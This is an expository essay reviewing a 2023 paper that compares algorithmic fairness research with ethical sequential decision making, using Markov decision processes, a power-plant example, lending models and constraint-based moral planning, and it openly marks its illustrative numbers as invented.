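# Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett on Fairness in Sequential Decision Making

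## What the paper is and the two fields it compares

*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientists Samer Nashed, Justin Svegliato and Su Lin Blodgett, compares two bodies of research that both aim to get automated systems to "do the right thing" but have developed largely apart. Algorithmic fairness grew out of machine learning and mostly studies predictive systems, which estimate something about each case separately, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The other field, which the authors call ethical decision making, grew out of older work on planning in artificial intelligence. It studies sequential decision-making systems, which choose a series of actions, each of which can change the situation the system faces next. Examples include self-driving cars and software that manages a power grid.

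The paper has no experiments. The authors argue from their reading of the two literatures and from a worked example about a power plant.

### The thesis

Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett conclude that the interventions which have become best practice in fairness research "may not be applicable to sequential decision making". By "interventions" they mean the ways researchers conceive of a moral concern, measure it and correct for it. They also argue that the two fields can learn from each other. Planning researchers have long had tools for reasoning about the later effects of a decision, which fairness researchers have recently begun to ask for. Fairness researchers are practised at asking whom a system harms and whether the harm follows old patterns of injustice. The authors knew of no rigorous study of those questions in a sequential system in actual use.

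Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett's claim is about whether a fairness method carries over from one kind of system to another. The obstacle is often practical. For example, a method that rebalances training data can't be used on a planner that has none. They do not make the much stronger claim that fairness rules designed for one-off decisions always fail once decisions have effects over time, which a single rule that held up over time would refute. Other researchers have shown that some fairness rules backfire over time, but that problem arises only where a rule can be applied in the first place. The authors also suggest that fairness could be a useful lens for judging what deployed sequential systems do, so they do not seem to think the whole approach is doomed.

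The wording "may not be applicable" is weak, though, because it is compatible with every fairness method turning out to be applicable. The sentence gets its content from the specific observations that lead up to it, so readers have to test those.

### Versions and authors

Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 13 January 2023. That autumn it was a poster in Boston at the ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization. The preliminary schedule lists it as number 34 on Tuesday 31 October (EAAMO, 2023). It is not among the 38 proceedings papers listed in dblp's *EAAMO 2023* (2023), and Nashed's CV lists it only as an invited talk. Its absence from the proceedings is weak evidence about its quality, since many other posters on the schedule are missing too.

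The conference's website also holds a revised text of *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, without the authors' names. The authors changed "the interventions" in the arXiv conclusion to "some of the interventions". They also added to the introduction the conclusions that some techniques "are not transferable for fundamental reasons" and that other concepts have potential for adoption. The revised claim therefore covers fewer methods and is firmer about the ones it covers. This seems better, because a reader can check the claim method by method.

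The authors also filled a gap on the fairness side. In the arXiv text, their discussion of how to correct a predictive system begins with changes to the data before training, and methods that constrain training come up only later, in a comparison with planning. The revised text has new paragraphs on both of the remaining options:

- In-processing changes the training itself, for example by adding a constraint or a penalty to the loss function (the number that training tries to make small), or by giving some training examples more weight.
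- Post-processing adjusts the outputs of a finished model. It needs only the predictions and the sensitive attributes of the people concerned, so someone without access to the model can do it.

Leaving in-processing in the background makes the two fields look further apart than they are. The constraints used in in-processing have a close counterpart in planning, while collecting and editing data transfers to planning less well than any other part of the fairness toolkit.

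When the paper appeared, Nashed was a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Svegliato was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Blodgett was at Microsoft Research Montréal. CHAI announced the paper at the end of January. Nashed and Svegliato came from planning. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) offered a way to make a planner obey a moral principle while it pursues its task. Blodgett came from fairness research. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and Daumé III, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that their motivations were often vague, with little moral reasoning.

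### Group and individual fairness

Fairness researchers have mostly studied systems that can withhold something people want or need, such as a job, a university place or release from custody. Their definitions of fairness draw on anti-discrimination law and theories of distributive justice, and generally concern how a system's failures are distributed among people.

Group fairness requires a chosen statistic to be similar across groups. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law or ethics forbids discrimination. If the statistic is the share of each group that gets a favourable decision, researchers call the requirement statistical parity.

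Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it an exact form. They start from a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which runs from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose of the decision to 1 for people who are wholly unlike. The system assigns each person x a set of outcome probabilities, M(x). The condition is

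D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D is simply the gap between the two people's chances of approval. Two people may have different chances, then, but the chances may not differ by more than the people do.

A bank can satisfy statistical parity and still violate individual fairness, as an example with invented numbers shows. The bank has ten applicants from each of two groups, and in each group five are good credit risks and five are poor ones. It approves exactly the five good risks from the first group and picks five applicants at random from the second. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so statistical parity holds. But a good risk in the first group is certain to get a loan, while an equally good risk in the second has a 50% chance. The distance between those two applicants is 0 and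 their chances differ by 0.5, so the bank has violated individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues used cases like this to argue that parity is not enough. Comparing the groups' error rates would have revealed the problem, because the bank refuses none of the good risks in the first group and, on average, half of those in the second.

Now suppose that eight of the ten applicants in the first group and two of the ten in the second are good risks, and that the bank approves every good risk and nobody else. Individual fairness holds if a good risk and a poor risk are at distance 1, but parity fails because the approval rates are 80% and 20%.

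Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness guarantees parity between two groups if and only if the Earthmover distance between them is small. This is the average distance that members of one group would have to move for the group's profile to match the other's. In the first case the distance is 0. In the second, six people out of ten would have to move a distance of 1, so it is 0.6, which equals the gap in approval rates.

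The distance condition depends on the distance d, which somebody has to supply. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be public and open to revision, perhaps set by a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and they counted its availability among the most challenging aspects of their framework. Neither the parity calculation nor the distance condition includes anything that happens after the decision, such as whether the borrower prospers or defaults.

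### Rules for acting, and the model behind them

Researchers in ethical decision making usually count a system as ethical if it follows a set of rules about which actions it must, may or must not take in a given situation. They commonly take these rules from moral philosophy, such as utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the golden rule. Some of the first prototypes were military, a field where the ethics of war already provided rules. In 2023, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett knew of no ethical decision-making system in real-world use, whereas "fair" predictive systems were already at work in public settings. Some of the contrast between the fields may therefore reflect their maturity more than any deep difference between predicting and planning.

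What these researchers build on is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of sequential choice with four parts:

- a set of states S, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), a number that scores taking action a in state s.

Developers usually describe a state by several variables, or state factors, such as a neighbourhood's current demand for power. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. If some earlier event still matters, the developer has to include it in the state.

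A policy π is a rule that gives an action π(s) for every state s. Its value function gives the total reward that the system can expect if it starts in a given state and follows the policy from there:

Vπ(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) Vπ(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29, to today's value. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count. If the process has no fixed end, a γ below 1 also keeps the total finite.

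The optimal value V∗(s) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. Once a planner has computed it for every state, the optimal policy follows. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard survey, give the rule:

π∗(s) = the action a that maximises R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V∗(s′)

In both versions of their paper, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett print a shortened form of the rule, in which the optimal action is the one that maximises V∗(s). But V∗(s) does not depend on the action, so all actions tie. This notational slip does not affect the argument, since their equation for V∗ just before it has the full expression. Computing a policy, however, requires the full rule, which takes the consequences of each action into account.

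Planning in this sense requires knowing the transition and reward functions in advance. If either is unknown, the system can instead use reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, observes the rewards and gradually improves its estimates. The authors focus on planning, where developers write the model themselves.

### The power plant

The authors illustrate this with a power plant that supplies several neighbourhoods. It has to provide power cheaply, avoid outages and limit the surplus it stores in batteries, which slowly lose energy. The plant meets either all of a neighbourhood's demand or none of it.

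The authors leave the quantities as symbols, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. The plant can generate 100 kW. Neighbourhood A demands 50 kW, B demands 40 kW and C demands 30 kW, for a total of 120 kW, which is 20 kW more than the plant can supply.

The state consists of the surplus, the price of power (low, normal or high), each neighbourhood's demand and whether each neighbourhood currently has its power. With three neighbourhoods, that makes eight state factors, none of which indicates who lives in which neighbourhood.

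At each step the plant raises or lowers the price and chooses which neighbourhoods, if any, to cut off. With three neighbourhoods, there are eight choices of which to cut off, including none, so there are 16 actions. The paper's definition of the actions doesn't let the plant keep the price unchanged. The transition function gives the probability that each neighbourhood's demand will rise or fall at a given price. The reward function sets the relative penalties for interrupting service, charging more than the power costs to generate, and storing a surplus.

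A classifier that judged each neighbourhood separately would suit this problem badly. The effect of a price change is uncertain, and what the plant does now changes the demand it faces next. Demand is currently 120 kW and capacity is 100 kW, so the plant cannot serve everyone, but cutting off any one of the three neighbourhoods would bring demand within capacity.

### The nineteen observations

In the arXiv text, the authors present their comparison as 19 numbered observations, in four groups that roughly follow a system's life cycle.

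| Stage | Number | What the observations cover |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 3 | The fields' different ideas of the right thing; how reasoning about consequences shapes what counts as ethical; fairness as a lens for judging outcomes |
| Development | 4 | Policies as the product; models as hypotheses about the world; states, actions and rewards as objects of analysis; the lack of scrutiny of design |
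| Evaluation | 5 | The need to deploy in order to evaluate fully; models inside larger systems; proxy measures of a policy's quality; the lack of methodical ethical evaluation; obstacles to outside audits |
| Mitigation | 7 | The limits of adding data; the limits of computation; the unpredictable effects of design choices on people; changes to rewards; constraints on behaviour; human involvement and explanation; the narrow range of people consulted |

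The revised text has 18 observations. The authors dropped the first, on the fields' different ideas of the right thing, but kept the contrast in the surrounding prose. Several of the remaining observations are based at least partly on the authors knowing of no research on some question. Later work can most easily make these observations outdated.

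## Choosing a standard of fairness for decisions that have later effects

Making the power plant's decisions fair first requires a standard of fairness. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* describes two established standards, which are equal failure rates across groups and obedience to moral rules in every state. Some researchers now propose measuring people's welfare over time instead.

### Failure rates, rules and welfare

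Equal failure rates are the easiest of these standards to check. A developer with a predictive model and some records can calculate the rates before anyone uses the system, and the result bears directly on the concerns of anti-discrimination law. But the formal definitions mostly cover only the people the system decides about. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett point out that this excludes, for example, business owners trying to hire and the dependants of someone eligible for parole. Failure rates can also be equal but high, as they would be if the plant cut off every neighbourhood on half of all days.

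A system breaks a rule if it takes one forbidden action in one state, however well it behaves elsewhere. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett therefore write that strict adherence to rules sets "a much higher standard". They add that rules which are expressive, effective and general are extremely hard to produce. The power plant, for example, can't obey "never cut off a neighbourhood" when demand exceeds capacity by 20 kW. It can obey "cut off as little demand as possible", but then it will always choose neighbourhood C, whose 30 kW is the smallest demand that covers the shortfall. As long as demand stays at these levels, C's residents lose power every time and the plant never breaks its rule. A better rule might take hospitals or past outages into account, but it would still fail people in situations that its writers did not foresee.

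If C's residents mostly belonged to one ethnic group, an audit comparing outages across groups could reveal the pattern, as Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett point out in observation 3.3. They knew of no research on how to conduct such an audit, or on when fairness is the right thing to look for.

Their observation 3.1, that the two fields' ideas of the right thing "differ fundamentally", seems overstated. It fits group fairness well, but the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues is also a rule that covers every case, since it applies to every pair of people. The moral theories that planning researchers have used include act utilitarianism, a rule about welfare that requires a system to choose whichever action has the best consequences. Rule-following is also a higher standard only in how strictly it binds, since a permissive rule is easy to obey.

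The paper discusses welfare in observation 3.2. Researchers tend to see a planner as something that changes the world, since it can account for the later effects of its actions. Measuring welfare would bring fairness research closer to that view, because welfare concerns how people fare overall and researchers can track it over time.

Choosing a standard also requires deciding how to combine different people's welfare. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, survey definitions that do this with a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's welfare into one score. Suppose one policy gives two neighbourhoods welfare of 2 and 8, and another gives them 4 and 5. The first policy is better by total welfare, 10 against 9, but the second is better if only the worse-off neighbourhood counts, 4 against 2. The generalised Gini function, one of those in the survey,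 sorts people from worst off to best off and gives each position a weight, so it covers both of these cases and those in between. Someone has to choose the weights, and people whose welfare isn't measured have a weight of zero.

Each of these standards therefore depends on a judgement about who counts and how much. In observation 6.7, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett argue that developers of sequential systems generally make such judgements without involving the full range of people affected, partly because the developers have little experience of qualitative or participatory methods. Researchers in human-computer interaction do have such methods, including ones in which the people affected help to design the system. The paper gives no count of projects to support its claim about developers, but the claim is plausible for a field whose systems were then mostly prototypes.

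### How a fair lending rule can lower scores

Does it matter in practice if a standard ignores later effects? Much of the case that it does goes back to Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, who studied a single round of lending. Their model has two groups, with A the disadvantaged one, and each group has its own distribution of credit scores. The bank sets a cut-off score for each group. A borrower with score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repayment raises the score by c₊ and default changes it by c₋, a negative number, so the expected change from a loan is

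Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

In their experiment, Liu and colleagues set the gain at 75 points and the loss at 150. The formula then becomes 225ρ(x) − 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the probability of repayment is above two-thirds. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying loses 15 points on average. People whom the bank refuses keep their current score.

As the bank lowers its cut-off for a group, it lends to the safest applicants first. These loans raise the group's mean score, but the gains shrink as the bank reaches riskier borrowers, and eventually further loans lower the score. At some approval rate, which the authors call the harm threshold, the losses cancel all the gains and leave the mean score unchanged. The mean score improves if the approval rate is below that threshold and declines if it is above. A fairness rule can produce any of these results, depending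 on the approval rate it leads the bank to adopt.

If a default costs a bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, a bank that cares only about profit will lend only to borrowers who are at least 80% likely to repay. Borrowers at that cutoff can expect to gain 30 points, so the bank stops lending well before the point at which borrowers could expect their scores to fall. Liu and colleagues proved that such a bank never lowers a group's mean score if the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does.

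Demographic parity, their name for statistical parity, can push the bank further. Suppose group A is 18% of the population and group B is 82%, as in their experiment. Raising the shared approval rate then brings in 18 borrowers from A for every 82 from B, and the bank stops when its losses on the 18 match its profits on the 82. If the last borrowers from B are 85% likely to repay (an invented figure), the last ones from A are only about 57% likely to repay, and their scores fall by about 21 points on average. The smaller group A is, the less the bank loses by lending to it unwisely. They proved that if lending to A at B's profit-maximising rate would lower A's mean score, parity will lower it too whenever A is a small enough share of the population.

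They also studied equality of opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. This rule too can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. If A's scores have the same spread as B's but are lower throughout, equality of opportunity can help A where parity harms A. In other cases it leads the bank to lend less to A than it would if it sought only profit. They found that each rule does better than the other in some cases, so neither is better in general.

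Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to compare Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, parity lowered the mean score of the Black group. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank was more cautious and parity did not lower the mean. Neither equality of opportunity nor plain profit-seeking lowered it in either case.

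The scores and repayment rates are real, but the 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the result depends on them. If a default lowered a score by only 75 points, a loan would help anyone more likely than not to repay. The model also treats refusal as harmless, which favours a cautious bank. The authors also showed that fairness rules do better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, and people who call for such rules often suspect that banks do this.

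They propose instead to maximise the disadvantaged group's mean score while capping the bank's loss of profit. This is a welfare standard, and applying it requires a reliable model of how loans affect people.

### Longer horizons

One round of decisions shows little about long-term effects. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated decisions about bank loans, college admissions and the allocation of attention, and concluded that single-step analyses can also give an incomplete picture. This limitation applies to the lending model as much as to the fairness rules it was meant to test. Google's *ML-fairness-gym* introduced the software for these simulations, which other researchers can use to build their own.

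*Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) models college admissions as an MDP. A college admits 15% of applicants each year and wants as many successful students as possible. Disadvantaged applicants, who make up 30% of the total, are as able as the rest, but social bias multiplies their chance of success by a factor s between 0 and 1. This factor is the MDP's state, and the college's decisions change it. Segal et al. measure fairness by how close s gets to 1.

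Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett tried several assumptions about how s changes. In one, role models matter. If the college admits disadvantaged applicants at the overall 15% rate, the bias disappears the next year, and if it admits none, s falls to 0.7. In another, s depends on how likely the admitted disadvantaged students are to succeed, compared with the other students. The college would reduce bias by setting a lower bar for disadvantaged applicants under the first assumption and a higher bar under the second.

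Segal and colleagues then varied the college's discount factor. When measured over one step, policies that gave more weight to the future were fairer but produced fewer successful students. Over 150 steps, they were fairer and produced more successful students, so the conflict between fairness and utility came from the short horizon.

This is encouraging, but the model makes agreement likely, because lower bias directly raises applicants' chances of success and so gives a patient college a selfish reason to reduce it. The stakes for the college were also small, since the share of all applicants who were admitted and succeeded stayed between about 13% and 14%. The fairness measure doesn't account for how the college treats people along the way, so a higher bar for disadvantaged applicants can count as fair. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett acknowledge that some would call such a bar unfair whatever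 its long-term effects.

Three papers from 2026 explore when the conflict goes away. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, require the gap between two groups' mean scores to stay below a limit after each round of decisions. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of the best achievable utility that a decision-maker can lose by obeying the limit. They proved that in a single round this price approaches 100% as the limit approaches zero, even if the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, simple investment policies keep the price low by favouring people whose scores should rise if selected, even if selecting them loses money at first. With the figures from the lending experiment, and a default costing four times what a repayment earns, lending to borrowers whose chance of repayment is between 67% and 80%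 loses money at first but should raise their scores.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when a fairer policy, once it has changed the population, leaves both the lender and the borrowers at least as well off and one of them better off. Under a Rawlsian standard, which tries to help the worse-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate, their condition is that disadvantaged applicants on whom the lender just breaks even must be cheaper for it to serve next time if it accepts them now than if it rejects them. Under a standard of equality between groups, the lender's gains on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its losses on the other. On credit-score data, policies that put only a small weight on fairness did worse than fairer ones when the lender bore costs only on the loans it made. But the researchers also found that a lender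 judged on the accuracy of its decisions can gain because applicants become less creditworthy, so a benefit to the lender does not prove that borrowers are better off.

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a lending simulator in which people who see their group refused loans apply less often. A lender that learned to reduce the wealth gap between two groups closed it and still earned two-thirds of the maximum profit. Under equality of opportunity, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. However, defaulting in this simulator does not make the borrower poorer, so lending widely can hurt only the lender. The simulator therefore leaves out the harm that made parity backfire in 2018.

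The results suggest that a one-off fairness rule can harm the people it should protect if decisions change their prospects in certain ways, but helps them under other conditions. Liu and colleagues point to work by Hu and Chen (2018), in which equal hiring rates in a temporary labour market lead to lasting equality in the permanent one. Researchers quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* found that the same constraint can have opposite effects in different settings. To know which case applies, a developer has to find out how the decisions affect people, but almost all of this evidence comes from models that assume what those effects are.

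### When to judge, and what to remember

A developer who knows a decision's later effects still has to decide when to check for fairness. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B is 40,000 doses behind A after two months, and people may fall ill in the meantime.

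Alamdari and colleagues start with a function that scores how well each party has done so far, such as the number of doses it has received. A second function turns those scores into a judgement of fairness. They then distinguish four kinds of fairness by when the judgement takes place:

- long-term fairness looks only at the end of the process;
- periodic fairness looks at regular intervals, such as every month;
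- anytime fairness looks at every step;
- bounded fairness looks whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

The two vaccine plans are equally fair over the long term, but when measured monthly, the gap between the countries averages 20,000 doses under the first plan and zero under the second.

The choice also matters in lending. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) reports policies under which two groups' chances of getting a loan differed widely for the first 20 steps but ended up close together, so people who applied early benefited little from the eventual balance. Passing a final check does not guarantee that fairness will last. In the model from *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance alone drives equal groups apart for a while, and a very small advantage for one group can make the separation permanent.

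All four kinds of fairness may depend on history, but an MDP has no record of the past beyond what its state includes. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett give the example of sharing 24 doughnuts among three children, who eat each doughnut as soon as they get it. The person handing them out can't see who has already had one. Similarly, the power plant's state includes which neighbourhoods have power now but not how often each has lost it, so a planner using that state can't make the neighbourhoods take turns going without power.

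The remedy is to add a memory to the state, such as a count of doughnuts for each child. Standard planning methods then work again, but the number of states grows. With three children, the counts can take 2,925 different combinations for 24 doughnuts and 20,825 for 48. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a memory in which older events gradually count for less, which keeps its size bounded however long the process runs. However, old inequalities then fade from the record even if nobody has made up for them. That may be acceptable for doughnuts, but for a neighbourhood that has suffered decades of neglect, it would remove much of what a fairness standard ought to take into account.

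## Building the decision model and correcting its behaviour

A developer who wants the power plant to meet a fairness standard has to include that standard in the decision model, because the planner uses only the model. Observation 4.2 of *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* describes such a model as a hypothesis. Developers write down what they think is true of the world, and the planner computes the best policy for that description. The policy is often provably optimal, but only for the model, so a harmful policy usually points to a fault in the model.

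### Where harm enters the model

A planner can't tell apart two situations that the state describes identically. The plant's state has no factor for medical equipment, so 30 kW that runs home ventilators counts the same as 30 kW that heats swimming pools. Factors that are too coarse also cause harm. If the developer leaves out the normal price, customers pay the high price on days when the normal one would have been enough. If the developer merges two neighbourhoods into one, both lose power when cutting off either would have covered the shortfall.

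The reward function puts every outcome on one scale, whoever it affects, so a large enough saving elsewhere will outweigh any outage, however serious, unless a limit prevents it. Philosophers dispute whether there is a principled way to build such a scale (Observation 4.3).

Wrong transition probabilities can cause harm. Suppose the model predicts that a high price lowers each neighbourhood's demand by 7 kW. Total demand would fall from 120 kW to 99 kW, just within capacity. If the real drop is 5 kW each, demand is 105 kW and someone loses power after paying more to avoid it. Correct probabilities can also cause harm. A neighbourhood may have frequent power failures because the utility neglected its cables for decades, perhaps along racial lines. A planner that uses the true failure rate may then cut that neighbourhood off more often, and checking the model for errors would not reveal the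 problem.

Adding the missing detail makes the model much larger. Leaving aside the battery surplus, three prices, five demand levels and two supply statuses give the three-neighbourhood plant 3 × 5³ × 2³ = 3,000 states. Six neighbourhoods give 3 × 5⁶ × 2⁶ = 3,000,000, because each new neighbourhood multiplies the total by ten. Finer measurement adds fewer states than new factors do. Using ten demand levels instead of five would give the three-neighbourhood plant 24,000 states.

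The detail may be worth including. If the developer splits B into two districts of 20 kW each, the plant can cover a 20 kW shortfall by cutting off one of them, leaving 20 kW unserved instead of 30, but the split requires 30,000 states. According to Observation 6.2, limits on computation limit how well such systems perform, whereas more computation generally doesn't improve a prediction. Developers therefore have to leave details out, guessing each time about what will matter.

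### Correcting the power plant

Suppose demand repeatedly peaks at 50 kW in A, 40 kW in B and 30 kW in C, price changes no longer help, and everyone has power between peaks. Each peak then begins in the same state, so a planner that minimises unserved power always cuts off C, as before, and leaves 30 kW unserved.

The developer of a predictive system might start by collecting more data. For a sequential system, this is often impractical or unsafe because the system generally has to act to produce the data (Observation 6.1). To learn how C's residents respond to repeated outages, the plant would have to impose repeated outages on them. A simulation avoids the danger, but Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett warn that many failures, especially those related to ethics, never appear in simulations.

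Changing the reward is easier. Say the developer adds a penalty for cutting off C, measured in kilowatts of unserved power. Cutting off C then counts as 30 kW plus the penalty, while cutting off B counts as 40 kW. A penalty below 10 kW doesn't change the decision. A penalty above 10 kW moves every outage to B and raises the unserved power to 40 kW. At exactly 10 kW, the two options tie. No penalty of this kind reliably makes neighbourhoods share the outages, because the state still has no record of earlier ones. According to Observation 6.4, changing the reward is the most popular way to modify such a system and also the least effective.

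Observation 6.5 supports using constraints. If no neighbourhood may lose power at more than half of the peaks, the policy that leaves the least power unserved, an average of 35 kW, is to toss a coin between B and C each time. The policy has to be random, since any fixed choice would cut off the same neighbourhood at every peak. A cap of one-third would add A to the random choice and raise the average to 40 kW. Below one-third no policy complies, because one neighbourhood has to lose power at each peak.

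Over a short run, the coin can still favour one neighbourhood. C has a 17% chance of losing power at least seven times in ten peaks. Adding a state factor that records which neighbourhood lost power last solves this, because the plant can then alternate strictly between B and C. The average is still 35 kW, but the factor has three possible values, so the model grows to 9,000 states. Alamdari and colleagues point out that COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, also took past allocations into account when deciding new ones.

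Memory also makes the penalty useful. If the developer penalises cutting off the same neighbourhood twice in a row, any penalty above 5 kW makes alternation the best policy, as long as later peaks count as much as the present one. The first penalty failed largely because the state lacked the relevant fact. Observation 6.4 is right that rewards control behaviour only indirectly, but it seems too harsh to call them the least effective correction without considering what the state records.

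### Moral rules as constraints

Svegliato and colleagues had already used constraints to enforce moral rules. They define an ethically compliant system by three parts: a decision model for the task, an "ethical context" containing the facts that matter morally, and a moral principle ρ that classifies every policy as moral or immoral. The system solves

maximise Vπ subject to ρ(π)

so it looks for the best policy among the moral ones. No gain on the task can buy an exception.

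One of their principles is based on W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which holds that people have several basic duties that can conflict. The developer lists the duties, sets a penalty for neglecting each one and chooses a tolerance τ. A policy is moral if

Σ d(s) Jπ(s) ≤ τ

where d(s) is the probability of starting in state s and Jπ(s) is the total penalty to expect from there:

Jπ(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) [φ(s′) + Jπ(s′)]

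Here φ(s′) is the sum of the penalties for duties neglected in state s′. The formula resembles a value function, with penalties in place of rewards. The tolerance limits the average penalty, not the penalty on each journey, so a policy with a 30% chance of incurring a penalty of 10 has an expected penalty of 3 and passes at a tolerance of 3. A stricter principle in the same paper, based on divine command theory, bans any action with even a small chance of leading to a forbidden state.

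Svegliato and colleagues find the policy with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under linear limits. The unknowns are discounted counts of how often the system takes each action in each state. The plant's cap fits this form because it limits the count for "cut off C at a peak" to half of the total for all actions at peaks.

They tested the method on a simulated car crossing a city, where obeying the rules made trips slower. They measured the loss as the "price of morality", the largest drop in value from any state compared with a car that had no moral rules. On three routes, banning speeding led to a loss of 15% to 20%, and also banning normal speed near heavy pedestrian traffic raised it to 21% to 28%. With duties, the loss was 16% to 24% at a tolerance of 3 and 7% to 19% at a tolerance of 9. When the car had to copy a cautious driver who avoided highways and crowded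 places, the loss on one route was 94%. A developer can at least see these losses and discuss them with the people affected.

The researchers also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the car in two ways, by defining duties and by editing the reward function. The car could break a speed rule at most once per trip on average, and could never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. When the experts defined duties, all of their policies were optimal and met the requirements. When they edited the reward function, most of the policies either were too slow or broke the rules. Defining duties took an average of 24 minutes, and editing the reward function took 45. The sample was small, and the task suited duties because "at most once on average" translates directly into a tolerance. The study shows that experts can express a given rule more reliably with duties, but it didn't test whether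 they can choose a good rule.

In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein extended the method to principles that require a model of each person affected. Their version of the Golden Rule forbids any action that lowers another agent's expected value by more than a set tolerance. They tested it on cars merging from two lanes into one. When some states carried a risk of an accident, no policy satisfied the principle at a tolerance below 0.5, and above that the car never gave way. Under a utilitarian principle, the car always, sometimes or never gave way, depending on the tolerance. They regard it as an advantage that a principle can rule out every policy, since this makes developers reconsider whether to automate the task. They admit that it remains hard to predict which policy a principle will produce.

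### Fairness as a constraint

Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett are enthusiastic about constraints, so it is surprising that they call fairness "usually not useful as an optimization constraint" in observation 6.3. They give the weak reason that the state typically doesn't include protected attributes. Yet observation 6.5 suggests limits on false negative rates, which are common in fairness research. The two observations aren't strictly contradictory, since a developer can limit the overall error rate without comparing groups.

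The plant's cap limits outages by neighbourhood and uses no protected attribute. The developer can adapt it to compare ethnic groups without adding any states to the planner, but needs census figures to do so. Suppose each neighbourhood has 1,000 residents, and a minority of 1,000 people is split into 600 in C and 200 in each of the other two. Under the coin toss, members of the minority lose power at 40% of peaks on average and everyone else at 30%. Both rates become 33% if the plant cuts off C at one-third of peaks and B at two-thirds, which leaves an average of 36.7 kW unserved.

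That works because the plant acts on whole neighbourhoods whose make-up is roughly fixed. A bank decides about individuals, so it needs to know each applicant's group to compare groups. In *Fairness with Dynamics* (2019), later published as *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Wen, Bastani and Topcu put group membership in the state. The rest of the state is the bank's estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. Repayment raises the estimate and default lowers it. Refusal also lowers it, because Wen and colleagues assume that rejected applicants turn to more expensive loans, whereas Liu and colleagues had treated refusal as harmless.

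The bank maximises profit, with an allowance for risk, while keeping the difference between the groups' long-run loan rates within 0.1. Wen and colleagues compared this policy with three others in a simulation based partly on American credit scores:

| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, no fairness limit | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Parity limit that ignores later effects | 10.41 | 0.14 |
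| Parity limit that includes later effects | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The fairness constraint removed three-quarters of the gap and reduced the bank's reward by 0.3%, whereas leaving race out of the decision produced the largest gap. Most of the improvement came from having any constraint, and modelling later effects added less. With equality of opportunity instead of parity, the constraint that ignored later effects left a gap of 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the one that included them. The authors chose the size of the harm from refusal by hand, so the figures show what can happen in such a model, not what happens to real borrowers.

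Wen and colleagues also proved that the best fair policy may have to be random, as with the plant's coin, and that in some models no fair policy exists. For a bank that doesn't know the transition probabilities, they suggest offering everyone the same chance of a loan until it has enough data to estimate them. By their formula, the length of this period grows at least as fast as the square of the number of states. For a problem with the plant's 3,000 states and 16 actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives more than 10²¹ trial runs. This is a worst-case guarantee, and practical methods need far less data, but it supports the warning in observation 6.1.

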